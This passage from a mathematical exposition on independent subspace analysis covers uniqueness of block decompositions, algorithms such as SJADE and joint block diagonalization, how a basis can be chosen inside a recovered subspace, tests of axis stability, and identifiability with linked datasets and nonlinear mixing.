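If U and V have only the zero vector in common, the block is reducible. In a basis formed from a basis of U followed by a basis of V, the first group of coordinates of sₖ depends only on y₁ and the second only on y₂. Since y₁ and y₂ are independent, so are the two groups. The regrouping of four coins in the previous section, from (a, b) and (c, d) to (a, c) and (b, d), is an example. One coin of each block goes into each part, so U and V are perpendicular lines, and the block (a, b) splits into two coins.

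If U and V overlap, the block contains an independent Gaussian. Gutch and Theis stated this in 2007 without giving the proof. An equation that Theis and colleagues used in 2011 for Gaussian subspaces leads to a short one. As before, let Hⱼ be the matrix of second derivatives of the logarithm of block j's characteristic function. The calculation for blocks of equal size carries over and gives

Σⱼ B₁ⱼHⱼ(pⱼ)B₂ⱼᵀ = 0,

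where the vectors pⱼ can be chosen freely because B is invertible. At the origin Hⱼ(0) = −I, because every block has identity covariance. Now set all the pⱼ except pₖ to zero. The rows of B that produce y₁ are perpendicular to those that produce y₂, so Σⱼ B₁ⱼB₂ⱼᵀ = 0, and the equation reduces to

B₁ₖ(Hₖ(p) + I)B₂ₖᵀ = 0 for every p.

For a Gaussian with identity covariance, H equals −I everywhere, so the bracket measures how far the block is from Gaussian. The equation means that uᵀ(Hₖ(p) + I)v = 0 for every u in U and v in V.

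Take a vector w of length 1 that lies in both subspaces. Since w is in V, the vector (Hₖ(p) + I)w is perpendicular to all of U. Since w is also in U and the matrix is symmetric, the same vector is perpendicular to all of V. But U and V fill the space, so it must be zero:

Hₖ(p)w = −w for every p.

Integrating this gives a logarithm of the form −½(wᵀp)² plus a function of the part of p perpendicular to w, so the characteristic function is a Gaussian factor times a factor for the rest of the block. Therefore wᵀsₖ is Gaussian and independent of the rest, which contradicts the assumption that there is no Gaussian independent component. For example, when g and h in the blocks (a, g) and (c, h) rotate into each other, all of (a, g) contributes to one part, and its Gaussian direction, which is the overlap, also contributes to the other.

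The logarithm exists only where the characteristic function is nonzero. The function is always nonzero near the origin, and its values there are enough to show that wᵀsₖ is Gaussian. A bounded source, such as the circle or the coin, has no Gaussian projection, which completes the contradiction in the bounded case. For unbounded sources, a full proof must also deal with zeros farther out. Theis and colleagues accounted for these zeros by writing their equation for the characteristic function itself and using logarithms only locally.

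Gutch and Theis (2012), in *Uniqueness of linear factorizations into independent subspaces*, went beyond the sketches and proved uniqueness for any random vector with finite covariance. They based an algorithm on the proof. They also stressed that the theorem makes it meaningful to estimate the dimensions of the subspaces. Researchers had already used algorithms that fix these dimensions in advance, for example on brain scans.

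### Finding the blocks in a finite sample

In a finite sample, blocks almost never look exactly independent, so a method that required exact independence would return one large block for nearly every dataset. Algorithms therefore need a tolerance for dependence between blocks. The user no longer has to choose the block size k but must choose this tolerance, which affects the block sizes the algorithm returns.

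Theis's 2006 algorithm, SJADE, makes the decision with a threshold θ. It uses fourth-order cumulants. For centred data, the cumulant of four coordinates is the average of their product minus what this average would be for Gaussian data with the same covariance. This cumulant is zero whenever the four coordinates do not all come from the same block. Theis arranges the cumulants into matrices. In the right basis, these matrices are all zero outside the same diagonal blocks.

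SJADE first looks for a rotation that makes the matrices as close to diagonal as possible. It then averages the rotated matrices, treats entries smaller than θ as zero, and reorders the coordinates until the remaining entries cluster in blocks along the diagonal. The sizes of these clusters are its estimate of the block sizes. The ICA algorithm JADE uses the same first step, which explains why it could recover subspaces even when the ICA assumption failed. Theis proved that a correct block solution, with the best basis inside each block, is a local optimum of this step. Other local optima may exist, so SJADE may find the wrong rotation.

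In one experiment, Theis took 10,000 samples from five independent sources with dimensions 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3. The first was a uniform variable, the next three were spread over the shapes of letters, and the last filled a three-dimensional shape. A random matrix mixed the ten coordinates. With θ = 0.015, SJADE returned blocks of sizes 1, 1, 1, 2, 2 and 3, so it had split one of the letter sources into two one-dimensional blocks.

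Theis used knowledge of the sources to rejoin the two halves. All the recovered sources then matched the originals up to order and an invertible map within each block. Theis counted this as experimental confirmation of the theorem, but it is better evidence that the method finds the subspaces than that it finds their sizes. Without the originals, nobody could have told which two of the three single coordinates belonged together, or whether any did.

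Another experiment tested the treatment of Gaussians with two Gaussian sources, a uniform source and a two-dimensional source, using 100,000 samples and θ = 0.01. SJADE separated the Gaussian part from the rest almost perfectly in 99 of 100 runs with random mixing matrices. On a score that is zero for perfect separation, the median was 0.0083, but the one failed run scored 3.48. The median excess kurtosis was close to zero for two of the recovered coordinates, as expected for Gaussians, and −1.2 for a third, as expected for a uniform variable. These results do not conflict with those of the other experiment, because this one had ten times as many samples and half as many coordinates, and its score measured leakage between the Gaussian part and the rest.

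The step that reorders the coordinates probably did not cause the letter to split. Theis also tested the procedure directly on 100 artificial matrices, each with 40 coordinates in ten blocks of one to six, with noise at about a third of the signal's power. With θ = 0.1, it recovered all ten sizes. But the entries inside these blocks were random numbers between −1 and 1, many of them far from zero. The entries that link a letter's coordinates depend on its shape and can be small enough to fall below the threshold. Theis reported that the results were quite sensitive to θ and that choosing it well was an unsolved problem.

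More data would not fix every error of this kind. Uniqueness means that the full distribution determines the decomposition, but an algorithm that uses only part of the distribution can still miss it. For the tetrahedron (a, b, c), every fourth-order cumulant that combines different coordinates is zero. The dependence shows up in the average of the product abc, which is 1, but SJADE does not use products of three coordinates. Even with unlimited data, it would return three single coordinates, while the theorem gives one irreducible block of three.

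### Choosing the tolerance

Maehara and Murota (2009), in *Algorithm for Error-Controlled Simultaneous Block-Diagonalization of Matrices*, found a more principled way to get blocks from a set of matrices. They look for a symmetric matrix Z that commutes with every matrix C in the set, meaning that ZC = CZ. Let P be an orthogonal matrix whose columns are eigenvectors of Z, with eigenvalues λ₁, …, λₙ. Then

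(PᵀCP)ᵢⱼ · (λᵢ − λⱼ) = 0,

so an entry of PᵀCP can be nonzero only if its two coordinates share an eigenvalue. Coordinates with the same eigenvalue form a block. If Z is a random choice among all the matrices that commute with the set, its eigenvalues coincide only where they have to, and the blocks are as small as possible.

With noisy matrices, Maehara and Murota require only that ZC and CZ differ by less than a tolerance ε. One can often choose ε from the calculation, which produces a list of numbers that are zero for exact solutions and small for approximate ones. In a small example with blocks of sizes 1, 1 and 2, the three smallest numbers were 0.000, 0.002 and 0.004, and the next was 8.007, so any cutoff between 0.004 and 8.007 gives the same blocks.

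On matrices that contained three noisy copies of the same structure, the method always found the finest blocks, while the diagonalization step of JADE never did. Both methods succeeded every time on a standard ISA test with two letter-shaped sources and two Gaussian ones. The difficulty with the tetrahedron remains, because the finest blocks of the cumulant matrices can be finer than the independent blocks of the data.

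When there is no clear gap, one can calibrate the tolerance by simulation. Theis, Kawanabe and Müller did this in 2011 to estimate the dimension of the non-Gaussian part. They ran their method many times on purely Gaussian data and recorded the largest eigenvalue from each run. They then counted an eigenvalue as a sign of non-Gaussian structure only if it exceeded the 95th percentile of these recorded values. On synthetic data from seven kinds of mixtures, with 100 repetitions, the estimated dimension was wrong in about 1 percent of the runs, and never by more than one. This problem is simpler than ISA because it only requires separating the Gaussian and non-Gaussian parts, without finding any blocks inside the non-Gaussian one.

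The choice of statistic can matter as much as the threshold. In *Independent Subspace Analysis Using Three Scatter Matrices*, Nordhausen and Oja (2011) mixed an exponential source with two sources shaped like Greek letters and drew 1,000 samples. They used two scatter matrices, which generalize the covariance matrix, to find five axes, and a third to group the axes into blocks. Finding the axes with the ordinary covariance matrix and a matrix of fourth moments recovered the letters poorly, but a pair of matrices designed to resist outliers worked much better.

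For the poorly estimated axes, the grouping also depended on the third matrix. In a matrix based on ranks, the largest correlation, 0.16, was between two axes from different letters. In a matrix based on the upper quartile of each coordinate, the two largest correlations, 0.27 and 0.20 in absolute value, were within the correct pairs. Nordhausen and Oja recommend trying several combinations on real data, but in their simulation they could see which combination was right because they knew the sources.

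An algorithm can also stop at the wrong solution even when the statistic is adequate. For *Independent subspace analysis is unique, given irreducibility*, Gutch and Theis drew 10,000 samples from a three-dimensional source on the edges of a cube and an independent two-dimensional source that filled a disc. They applied 200,000 random orthogonal matrices and measured the remaining dependence between the first three coordinates and the last two. Besides the correct solution, they found two local minima, in which the cube and the disc had roughly exchanged one or two coordinates.

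Among the random matrices, the best one near the correct solution had a dependence of 0.0135, while one near a wrong solution had 0.0107, so taking the lowest value would have given the wrong subspaces. After a finer search around each minimum, the correct solution reached 0.0002 and the wrong ones stopped at 0.0055 and 0.0053. The measure had a single best minimum, as the theorem predicts, but finding it required the finer search. Gutch and Theis expected that enough samples would identify the true sources, and left the proof for later work.

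## What stays arbitrary inside a recovered subspace, and how a basis can be chosen

If an algorithm has found the right blocks, the uniqueness theorem implies that only their order and the basis inside each one remain arbitrary. Many quantities are the same in every basis, so how much the choice of basis matters depends on what one wants to know about a block.

### Quantities that do not depend on the basis

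A change of basis in block m replaces the columns Aₘ with AₘLₘ and the coordinates sₘ with Lₘ⁻¹sₘ, where Lₘ is any invertible matrix. Let Bₘ be the rows of A⁻¹ for that block, so that sₘ = Bₘx, and let Σₘ be the covariance matrix of sₘ. A quantity is basis-independent if it has the same value for every Lₘ.

| Quantity | Formula | Effect of a change of basis |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace | span of the columns of Aₘ | none |
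| Projection onto it along the other subspaces | Pₘ = AₘBₘ | none |
| Contribution of the block to x | xₘ = Pₘx | none |
| Whitened norm | √(sₘᵀΣₘ⁻¹sₘ) | none |
| Distribution of the whitened block | | rotated or reflected |
| One coordinate of sₘ, or its sign | | becomes a mixture of all coordinates in the block |
| One column of Aₘ, or "the first axis" | | becomes a mixture of all columns in the block |

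Lahat (2012), in *Second-Order Multidimensional Independent Component Analysis*, bases the theory on the projections Pₘ, which satisfy PₘAₘ = Aₘ and PₘAⱼ = 0 for every other block j. Lahat and Jutten, in *Joint Blind Source Separation of Multidimensional Components*, also treat the task as estimating subspaces. They measure an algorithm's error on the contributions xₘ, so a rotation inside a block doesn't change the measured error.

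The whitened norm does not depend on the basis, even though it is computed from coordinates that do. In the example of the circle and the coin, the circle's contribution (0.6, 0.8, 0) had coordinates (0.6, 0.8) in one basis and (−0.2, 0.8) in a sheared one. Their ordinary lengths are 1 and 0.82. But the covariance matrix also changes, from ½I in the first basis to the matrix with rows (1, −½) and (−½, ½) in the second. Dividing by the covariance, as in the table, gives a squared norm of 2 in both bases.

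The angle between two points of a block, with coordinates sₘ and tₘ, does not depend on the basis if it is computed from sₘᵀΣₘ⁻¹tₘ, because a change of basis leaves this product unchanged. One can also measure the angle between the two points' contributions directly in the observation space, but that angle depends on the units of the sensors. Both choices are valid, though they generally give different angles. An angle between two lists of raw source coordinates has no meaning unless a metric is specified.

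The individual coordinates may have no physical counterpart either. In simulated maps of the sky, Lahat separated the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe, from the emission of our galaxy. Several physical processes produce the galactic emission, but their number did not give the dimension that the separation needed, so Lahat had to find a workable one by comparing models of different sizes. A column of A inside such a block therefore need not correspond to one process.

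### Directions that the data single out

The shape of a particular distribution may be enough to choose a basis inside a recovered subspace. Theis and colleagues write of the non-Gaussian subspace that "no basis within the signal subspace can be chosen without additional knowledge". That is correct for their model as a whole, which allows any distribution inside the subspace, because no single rule yields a basis for all of them.

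Let z be the whitened coordinates of a block, and consider a rule that computes a vector v from the distribution of z. Another whitened basis replaces z by Qz and Aₘ by AₘQᵀ, where Q is orthogonal. If the rule uses only lengths, angles and probabilities, its result in the new basis is Qv. In the observation space this is

AₘQᵀ · Qv = Aₘv,

the same vector as before. The coordinates of the direction depend on the basis, but the direction does not.

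"The direction of highest density" is a rule of this kind, and so is the average of ‖z‖²z, which points towards the side where the distribution has its longer tail. "The first coordinate axis" is not, because it refers to the basis. For the source shaped like an A, the average of ‖z‖²z must lie on the letter's mirror line, because reflecting the letter across that line leaves it unchanged. If the average isn't zero, it points to the same end of the line in every basis, but telling whether that end is the top requires knowing how an A is normally drawn.

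Rules that involve density or angle also require a metric. In the sheared basis, the uniform circle becomes an ellipse with nearly seven times as many points per degree along its long axis as along its short one. A search for the direction of highest density would find the long axis, which is purely a product of the shear. Whitening first avoids this mistake because it derives the metric from the data.

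### The circle and seven points on it

A rule can return a single vector for a block only if every symmetry of the block leaves that vector fixed. Suppose the rule returns v for z, and let Q be a symmetry, meaning that Qz has the same distribution as z. The rule must then return v for Qz, but it must also return Qv for Qz, so Qv = v.

Every rotation leaves the uniform distribution on a circle unchanged, but every rotation except the identity moves every nonzero vector. Therefore, no rule based on the distribution can single out a direction, regardless of the amount of data.

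Suppose the circle is replaced by seven equally likely points spaced equally around it, one for each day of the week. Seven rotations map this set to itself, by multiples of 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees, including the rotation by zero. There are also seven reflections, each across the line through the center and one of the points, so the block has 14 symmetries. Seven directions now tie for highest density. A rule can return the set of all seven, which is the same in every basis, but it can't pick out one of them.

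Labelling one point "Monday" leaves only two of the 14 symmetries, the identity and the reflection through Monday. Monday's direction is then a definite vector in the observation space, the same in any basis. Labelling Tuesday as well rules out the reflection, which fixes the sense of rotation. One can then take Monday's direction as the first axis and the perpendicular direction on Tuesday's side as the second. Starting from Monday is a convention, since all seven labelled directions are equally well determined.

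Labels are unnecessary if the distribution is less regular. If Mondays were twice as common as the other days, the density alone would identify Monday's direction, leaving only the reflection undetermined. Real data usually has small irregularities like this, so exact symmetry is rare, but the irregularities may be too small to measure.

### Principal components and scatter matrices

Principal component analysis chooses the perpendicular directions in which the data vary most. It fixes a basis, up to signs, exactly when the variances along these directions are all different. Whitening makes these variances all equal to 1, so principal component analysis cannot fix a basis for whitened data.

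Without whitening, one can apply the method to the contribution xₘ in the observation space. This also fails for the circle and the seven points, because both have the same variance in every direction. It would appear to succeed if one sensor used a different unit. In the coin example, doubling the first sensor's readings changes the circle's variances from ½ and ½ to 2 and ½, so the first principal component points along that sensor's axis. This is the direction of greatest variance in the recorded numbers, but it reflects the units as much as the source.

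Software returns principal components even when the true variances are equal. In 1,000 points drawn from a whitened circle, the larger sample variance is typically about 1.03 and the smaller about 0.97. The program orders its two axes by these variances, but the axes from a new sample would point in completely different directions.

A second matrix can be used to choose a basis after whitening. Tyler, Critchley and colleagues (2009), in *Invariant co-ordinate selection*, compare two scatter matrices, which transform in the same way as the covariance matrix under a linear change of coordinates. Their method whitens the data with one matrix and then takes the principal components of the other. Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen (2021), in *On the usage of joint diagonalization in multivariate statistics*, state that if the eigenvalues in the second step are all different, the resulting coordinates are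 the same, up to their signs, whatever linear coordinate system the data came in. Neither principal components nor whitened coordinates have this property.

The eigenvalues measure a kind of kurtosis, so the method needs a block whose tails differ between directions. Nordhausen and Oja assumed distinct eigenvalues in their ISA model and noted that this is more restrictive than Theis's definition. The assumption excludes the circle, because all scatter matrices of an elliptically symmetric distribution are proportional to one another.

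It also excludes the seven points, whichever two scatter matrices are used. If a rotation by 51.4 degrees leaves a block's distribution unchanged, it also leaves the block's scatter matrices unchanged, and the only symmetric 2 × 2 matrices unchanged by this rotation are multiples of the identity.

Nordhausen and Oja suggest fixing the signs by requiring the mean of each coordinate to exceed its median. This works whenever the two differ. For example, the seven points along the line through Monday have mean 0 and median −0.31 if Monday is on the positive side, so the rule makes Monday's coordinate positive. The rule cannot fix the sign of a coordinate with a symmetric distribution, because its mean and median are equal.

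### ICA and sparsity inside a block

An irreducible block has no independent coordinates, but one can still look for the least dependent ones. Many ICA algorithms do this using fourth moments. For both the whitened circle and the seven points, the excess kurtosis is −1.5 in every direction, so it gives no reason to prefer one basis over another. The average of any product of up to six coordinates is also the same for the seven points as for the circle. An algorithm that uses only fourth moments therefore can't distinguish the two, even with unlimited data.

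For the block (g, eg) from the previous section, by contrast, ICA turns the axes onto the two crossing diagonals where the points lie, because the excess kurtosis is 3 along the diagonals and 0 along each original coordinate. Scatter matrices would not find the diagonals, because the block looks the same after a quarter turn, which makes all its scatter matrices multiples of the identity.

Szabó, Póczos and Lőrincz, in *Separation Theorem for Independent Subspace Analysis with Sufficient Conditions*, analyse this kind of symmetry for ICA methods that minimize the entropy of each coordinate. If a two-dimensional source has the same distribution after a quarter turn, its projections onto directions a quarter turn apart have the same entropy. So if one direction minimizes the entropy, the three directions reached from it by quarter turns do too, and the four form one pair of perpendicular axes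 with both signs. If no other direction reaches the same minimum, the axes are fixed up to order and sign. If the source has full rotational symmetry, every projection has the same distribution and therefore the same entropy, so every basis is equally good.

Even when ICA gives a definite answer, that answer depends on the measure of dependence and on whether the data are whitened first. Stögbauer, Kraskov and colleagues point out in *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information* that the least dependent coordinates need not be uncorrelated. Restricting the search to rotations of whitened data is safe if the sources are independent, but inside an irreducible block it can exclude the least dependent coordinates.

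A related approach rotates the basis until the coordinates are as sparse as possible, so that each observation has few large ones. A simple version minimizes the average of |z₁| + |z₂|. This works well for the crossing diagonals, where the average falls from 1.60 in the original basis to 1.13 in the basis along the diagonals, because exactly one coordinate is then nonzero at a time. For the circle, the average is 1.80 at every angle, so this method can't select a basis.

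The seven points fall in between. Their average varies from 1.793 to 1.804 and is lowest when one axis passes through a point. This happens at seven positions of the axes, 12.9 degrees apart, so the rule reflects a real feature of the distribution but leaves seven positions to choose from. The average differs by only 0.6 percent between the best and worst positions, and a small sample could easily hide that difference.

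A program for finding sparse axes will return one of these positions without indicating that there are six others. Two people who run it from different starting points might disagree about whether the first axis represents Monday or Thursday.

### Labels and trained probes

Labels can determine a basis when the distribution does not, but only if the rule for choosing the basis uses them individually. Nordhausen and Ruiz-Gazen describe scatter matrices built from labels, such as the covariance matrix of the class averages. For the seven days, the class averages are the seven points themselves, and their covariance matrix is a multiple of the identity. Exchanging the names of the days would not change this matrix, so it can't be used to tell one day from another. But the average of the Monday observations gives Monday's direction.

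With a coarser label, even the covariance matrix of the class averages is enough to fix a direction. If the only labels are "weekend" and "weekday", the two averages lie on a line that passes through the centre and midway between Saturday and Sunday, and the matrix determines this line.

A probe is a simple model trained to predict a label from the data. Take a linear probe fitted by least squares, which predicts a label y from wᵀsₘ. If the basis changes by Lₘ, the fitted weights become Lₘᵀw, and the prediction is the same as before:

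(Lₘᵀw)ᵀ Lₘ⁻¹sₘ = wᵀsₘ.

A change of basis therefore changes the weights but not the predictions. The weights transform by Lₘᵀ, while the coordinates transform by Lₘ⁻¹. In whitened coordinates the two rules coincide because Lₘ is orthogonal, so Lₘᵀ = Lₘ⁻¹. In raw coordinates, the direction used to read a label can differ from the direction in which the average observation moves as the label changes.

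Common penalties on the probe's weights weaken this guarantee. With a penalty on the length of w, which people add to prevent overfitting, the predictions stay the same if the basis is rotated but not if it is sheared. With a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights, even a rotation can change the predictions, so the coordinate a probe seems to use may reflect the arbitrary basis it was trained in.

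A successful probe also doesn't show that the block has a preferred axis. On the uniform circle, a probe trained to separate the upper half from the lower half will recover the vertical direction, and one trained to separate left from right will recover the horizontal direction equally well. Each direction is well defined given its labels, but only the labels, not the shape of the circle, distinguish it from other directions.

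### Why ICA programs return definite axes

In Theis's test from the first section, no ICA algorithm ever recovered the original mixing matrix, although JADE and Extended Infomax found the blocks.

The Amari error, the score in that test, would have been misleading on its own, because a perfect ISA solution can score like a poor ICA solution. The error is zero only if the estimated unmixing matrix times the true mixing matrix is a rescaled permutation. If a solution gets both blocks exactly right but the axes of the two-dimensional block are turned by an angle θ of up to 45 degrees, the error is ⅔ tan θ in the normalized form that Stögbauer and colleagues use. At 45 degrees this is 0.67, and the maximum for three coordinates is 2.

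JADE's success follows from Theis's theorem that a correct block solution with the best basis inside each block is a local optimum for JADE. The best basis is the one that maximizes the sum of squared diagonal entries of the cumulant matrices. Rotations preserve the sum of all squared entries of a matrix, so maximizing this sum is the same as minimizing the sum of squared off-diagonal entries. Theis calls a solution block-optimal if it uses the best basis in every block.

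To see why, start from such a solution and rotate two axes slightly into each other. If both lie in the same block, the sum can't increase, because the basis there is already the best one. If they lie in different blocks, the entry that links them is zero in every matrix. Let a and b be their two diagonal entries in one of the matrices, and let ε be the sine of the angle of rotation. The sum of squares for this matrix then changes by

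−2(a − b)²(ε² − ε⁴),

which is never positive. (Theis prints a² + b² in place of (a − b)² in the term with ε². With the correct factor, there is no change at all if a = b in every matrix, which for JADE requires both axes to have zero excess kurtosis, as two Gaussian axes do.)

Theis checks the rotations one pair of axes at a time. Rotating several pairs at once adds cross terms that the printed proof omits. But for a two-dimensional block and a single source, as in the test, a short calculation shows that these terms never outweigh the others.

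Besides separating the blocks, JADE selects axes inside each one by maximizing a sum of squared cumulants within the block. For a source shaped like a letter, this usually gives definite axes that a new sample would roughly reproduce, though they need not be the axes in the original mixing matrix. For the circle, the sum is the same for every basis, so the axes that JADE returns depend on sampling noise and on where the search began.

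The theorem does not cover Extended Infomax, which uses a different criterion. Szabó and colleagues give a condition for methods based on entropy. Let H be the entropy of a variable. If every source satisfies

H(w₁u₁ + … + w_d u_d) ≥ w₁²H(u₁) + … + w_d²H(u_d)

for all weights with w₁² + … + w_d² = 1, where u₁, …, u_d are its coordinates in a suitable basis, then one can solve the ISA problem by running ICA and regrouping its outputs. Elliptically symmetric sources satisfy the condition, and so do two-dimensional sources that look the same after a quarter turn, provided the entropy has a minimum. Nothing guarantees it for an arbitrary source, and an ICA algorithm can then mix coordinates from different blocks.

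Forcing single axes onto a block can also make the blocks less accurate. Lahat and Jutten simulated six linked mixtures with blocks of dimensions 1, 4 and 5. They ran the same algorithm both with the correct block sizes and with ten separate sources, whose estimates they then grouped into the correct blocks. Over 94 random choices of the mixing matrices, the block version always ended at the same value of its criterion, to within about one part in a hundred million, while the single-source version ended at a range of higher values. In another 100 runs with new samples, the single-source version's mean squared errors for the three blocks' contributions were 0.012, 0.0058 and 0.0049, about twice those of the block version.

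By contrast, Szabó and colleagues report that ICA followed by regrouping sometimes gave better subspaces than a direct search for blocks. The two findings are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Lahat and Jutten compared two versions of one algorithm on data that fit its assumptions, and the block version used the correct model for those data. Szabó and colleagues compared ICA with general search methods, which face a much harder optimization problem and can stop at a poor solution.

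### Testing whether an axis is stable

These programs return axes whether or not the data determine them, so that has to be tested separately. Stögbauer and colleagues rotate each pair of outputs through all angles and record their mutual information, which is zero exactly when the two outputs are independent. They then subtract the lowest value from the average over all angles. If the difference is large, one position of the axes is clearly better than the others, and if it is near zero, the angle is arbitrary.

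One test of this used a mixture of seven signals: two speech recordings, uniform noise, two Gaussian noises, and a sine and a cosine of the same frequency. The sine and cosine together trace a circle, so they form a block with no preferred axes.

| Pair of outputs | Mutual information at the best angle | Change under rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the speech signals and the uniform noise | near zero | large |
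| The two Gaussian noises | near zero | near zero |
| Sine and cosine | well above zero | near zero |

Both numbers are necessary because the choice of axes looks equally arbitrary for the Gaussian pair and the circle, even though the Gaussian pair consists of two independent signals and the circle is a single irreducible block. A fourth combination, in which both numbers are large, would indicate a dependent block that still has preferred axes. The crossing diagonals are an extreme case, since with unlimited data their mutual information is ln 2 at the best angle and infinite at every other.

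Meinecke, Ziehe and colleagues, in *Estimating the Reliability of ICA Projections*, use resampling instead. They draw new datasets from the observations with replacement, repeat the separation on each one, and record how much each rotation angle varies. They define the uncertainty of an axis as the largest variance among the angles that move it. In a later paper, they used resampling to find stable multidimensional components as well as single ones. For a circle, the angles between the block and the other sources should be stable, while the angle inside the block should be unstable.

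An axis may be unstable because of the method rather than the data. In one experiment, Meinecke and colleagues mixed two audio signals, uniform noise and two Gaussian noises. JADE gave stable axes for the audio signals and the uniform noise. TDSEP, which relies on correlations over time, gave stable axes only for the audio signals, because the uniform noise has no such correlations. JADE would have a similar problem with the seven points, which differ from a circle only in moments that JADE does not use.

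We can't tell from stability what an axis represents, either. Meinecke and colleagues also analysed magnetic brain recordings from a person who heard alternating 30-second periods of music and silence. None of the JADE axes was stable, but three of the TDSEP axes were. One followed the music, with a correlation of 0.7. The second was a slow drift that is always present in such measurements, and the third was a measurement artefact.

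## Uniqueness with several datasets, side information and nonlinear mixing

TDSEP, which separates signals by their correlations over time, belongs to a family of methods that can work even when every source is Gaussian. These methods use only covariances, but they combine several covariance matrices, for example one for each stretch of time, frequency band or dataset.

Two independent Gaussian sources with variance 1 have the same joint distribution after any rotation. Now suppose the first source's variance rises from 1 to 4 halfway through the recording, while the second's stays at 1. In the second half, outputs rotated by an angle θ have covariance −(3/2) sin 2θ, which is zero only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees.

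### Covariances that change

For blocks, let C(q) be the covariance matrix of the data in stretch q and S(q) that of the sources. The mixing matrix stays the same throughout, so

C(q) = A S(q) Aᵀ for q = 1, …, Q,

and every S(q) is zero outside the same diagonal blocks. Joint block diagonalisation is the search for one matrix W that makes all the matrices W C(q) Wᵀ block-diagonal at once.

Lahat compares the number of distinct entries in the matrices C(q) with the number of unknowns, leaving out the free choice of basis in each block. The surplus is

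(Q/2 − 1)(n² − d₁² − … − d_M²).

One covariance matrix has fewer independent entries than there are unknowns, and two have exactly as many. Two are still not enough for blocks of more than one dimension, because some change of basis always diagonalises both at once, splitting every block into single coordinates. With three or more stretches, a block can be irreducible in a second-order sense, meaning that no single change of basis splits all its covariance matrices in the same way. An example is a two-dimensional Gaussian cloud that is round in the first stretch, elongated horizontally in the second and elongated diagonally in the third.

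For irreducible blocks of this kind, Lahat proved that the covariances determine the subspaces with one exception. Separation fails if two blocks have the same dimension and their covariance matrices satisfy

Sⱼ(q) = M Sᵢ(q) Mᵀ for every q,

with the same invertible matrix M each time. For single sources, this means that the two variances always rise and fall in proportion. If M is the identity, the sum and the difference of the two blocks are uncorrelated in every stretch, so they fit as well as the blocks themselves. Lahat's proof analyses small errors around the correct solution, so strictly speaking it only excludes rival solutions nearby.

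The extra covariances separate Gaussian blocks, but an arbitrary invertible matrix remains free inside each one. Comparing two covariances can give axes within a block, but the axes can depend on which two are compared. For the Gaussian cloud, comparing the first two stretches gives the horizontal and vertical axes, while comparing the first and third gives the diagonals. These axes must differ, because a pair that suited every stretch would split the block.

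Too little variation can also create blocks. *End-to-End Identifiable Recurrent Switching Dynamical Systems* (2026) deals with time series that switch between regimes. With two regimes and uncorrelated sources, the columns of A are eigenvectors of C(2)C(1)⁻¹, and the eigenvalues are the ratios of the sources' variances in the two regimes. If several sources have the same ratio, the matrix determines only the subspace spanned by their columns of A. The paper proves that the mixing is then identifiable up to order and an invertible matrix within each group of sources with equal ratios, even if the sources in a group are independent of each other.

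### Linked datasets

Independent vector analysis grew out of sound separation, where engineers often treat each frequency band as its own ICA problem. The outputs in each band come in arbitrary order, so it is unclear which outputs belong together across bands. Independent vector analysis analyzes all K bands, or any other K datasets, together. Each dataset has its own mixing matrix, and the sources within it are independent of each other, but each source may depend on one source in each of the other datasets. Such linked sources can be thought of as copies of one source.

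Anderson, Fu and colleagues (2013), in *Independent Vector Analysis*, showed that for samples drawn independently, this fails exactly when two sources meet two conditions on some set of datasets. Within that set, each source's copies are jointly Gaussian and independent of its copies in the other datasets, and rescaling the copies turns the covariance matrix of one source into that of the other. With one dataset, any variance can be rescaled to match any other, so the condition reduces to Comon's limit of at most one Gaussian source. With two datasets, Gaussian sources are separable if the correlation between a source's two copies has a different absolute value for each source.

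The links also give the sources a common order in all datasets, unless two sources can be swapped within a subset of the datasets. This is possible when each source's copies in that subset are independent of its copies in the other datasets. The scale and sign of every copy remain arbitrary.

If the datasets are stacked into one long vector, the K copies of a source form a block, which ISA would recover only up to an arbitrary K × K matrix. Independent vector analysis leaves only K scale factors undetermined because it uses the knowledge of which sensors belong to which dataset. Mixing copies from different datasets would violate its assumption that each dataset has its own mixing matrix.

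Lahat and Jutten allow the linked sources to be blocks. A block of dimension d is then determined only up to one invertible d × d matrix per dataset. For the four-dimensional block in their six linked mixtures, this leaves 6 · 16 = 96 free numbers, compared with 24² = 576 for the stacked block. They left the full identifiability question open, but *Independent vector analysis* (2025), an introduction for statisticians, credits them with proving identifiability in 2019 under necessary and sufficient conditions.

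### Why independence is not enough when mixing is nonlinear

Now let x = f(s), where f can be any smooth invertible function. Suppose we have two independent Gaussian sources with mean 0 and variance 1, and we rotate each point around the origin by an angle that depends on its distance from the origin. This leaves the distribution on every circle around the origin unchanged, so the joint distribution is unchanged too. The new coordinates are therefore also independent, but each is a nonlinear mixture of both sources.

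Non-Gaussian sources no longer prevent this, because a nonlinear function can reshape each source into a Gaussian, apply the whirlpool, and reshape the results back. Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, describe such false solutions generally as transformations that leave the distribution of the sources unchanged.

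Whole blocks can mix in the same way. Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Games*, rotate one Gaussian block by an angle that depends on the length of another. For any fixed value of the second block, the rotation leaves the first block's distribution unchanged, so the two blocks are still independent. But the rotated block is now a function of both original blocks, so independence doesn't even determine the blocks.

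Buchholz and colleagues proved that if f preserves angles locally, single sources in three or more dimensions are identifiable up to order, signs, a shift and one common scale factor, given mild regularity and at most one Gaussian. Preserving volume, as the whirlpool does, is not enough to make them identifiable.

### Side information

Another way to restore identifiability is to observe an auxiliary variable u, such as a class label or an experimental condition, that changes the distribution of the sources. For example, if one condition makes points on the right of the plane more common, the whirlpool spreads this excess around the rings, and the twisted coordinates are generally no longer independent.

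Zheng and Zhang (2023), in *Generalizing Nonlinear ICA Beyond Structural Sparsity*, state a theorem for mixtures of single sources and blocks. The single sources, s_I, are independent, and u does not affect them. The other n_D coordinates, s_D, form irreducible blocks that change with u and are independent of one another for each value of u. The function f has second derivatives, maps different sources to different observations, and has a Jacobian (its matrix of first derivatives) of full column rank. There are four conditions:

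1. For each row of the Jacobian, the entries for s_I vary enough between points to span every direction that their pattern of zeros allows. Let T(s) be the matrix that turns the true Jacobian into the estimated one. Some constant matrix with the same zeros as T(s) must also turn these rows into rows with the zeros of the estimated Jacobian.
2. For each value of u, list the first and second derivatives of the log density of s_D with respect to each of its coordinates. For some 2n_D + 1 values of u, subtracting the first list from the others gives 2n_D linearly independent vectors.
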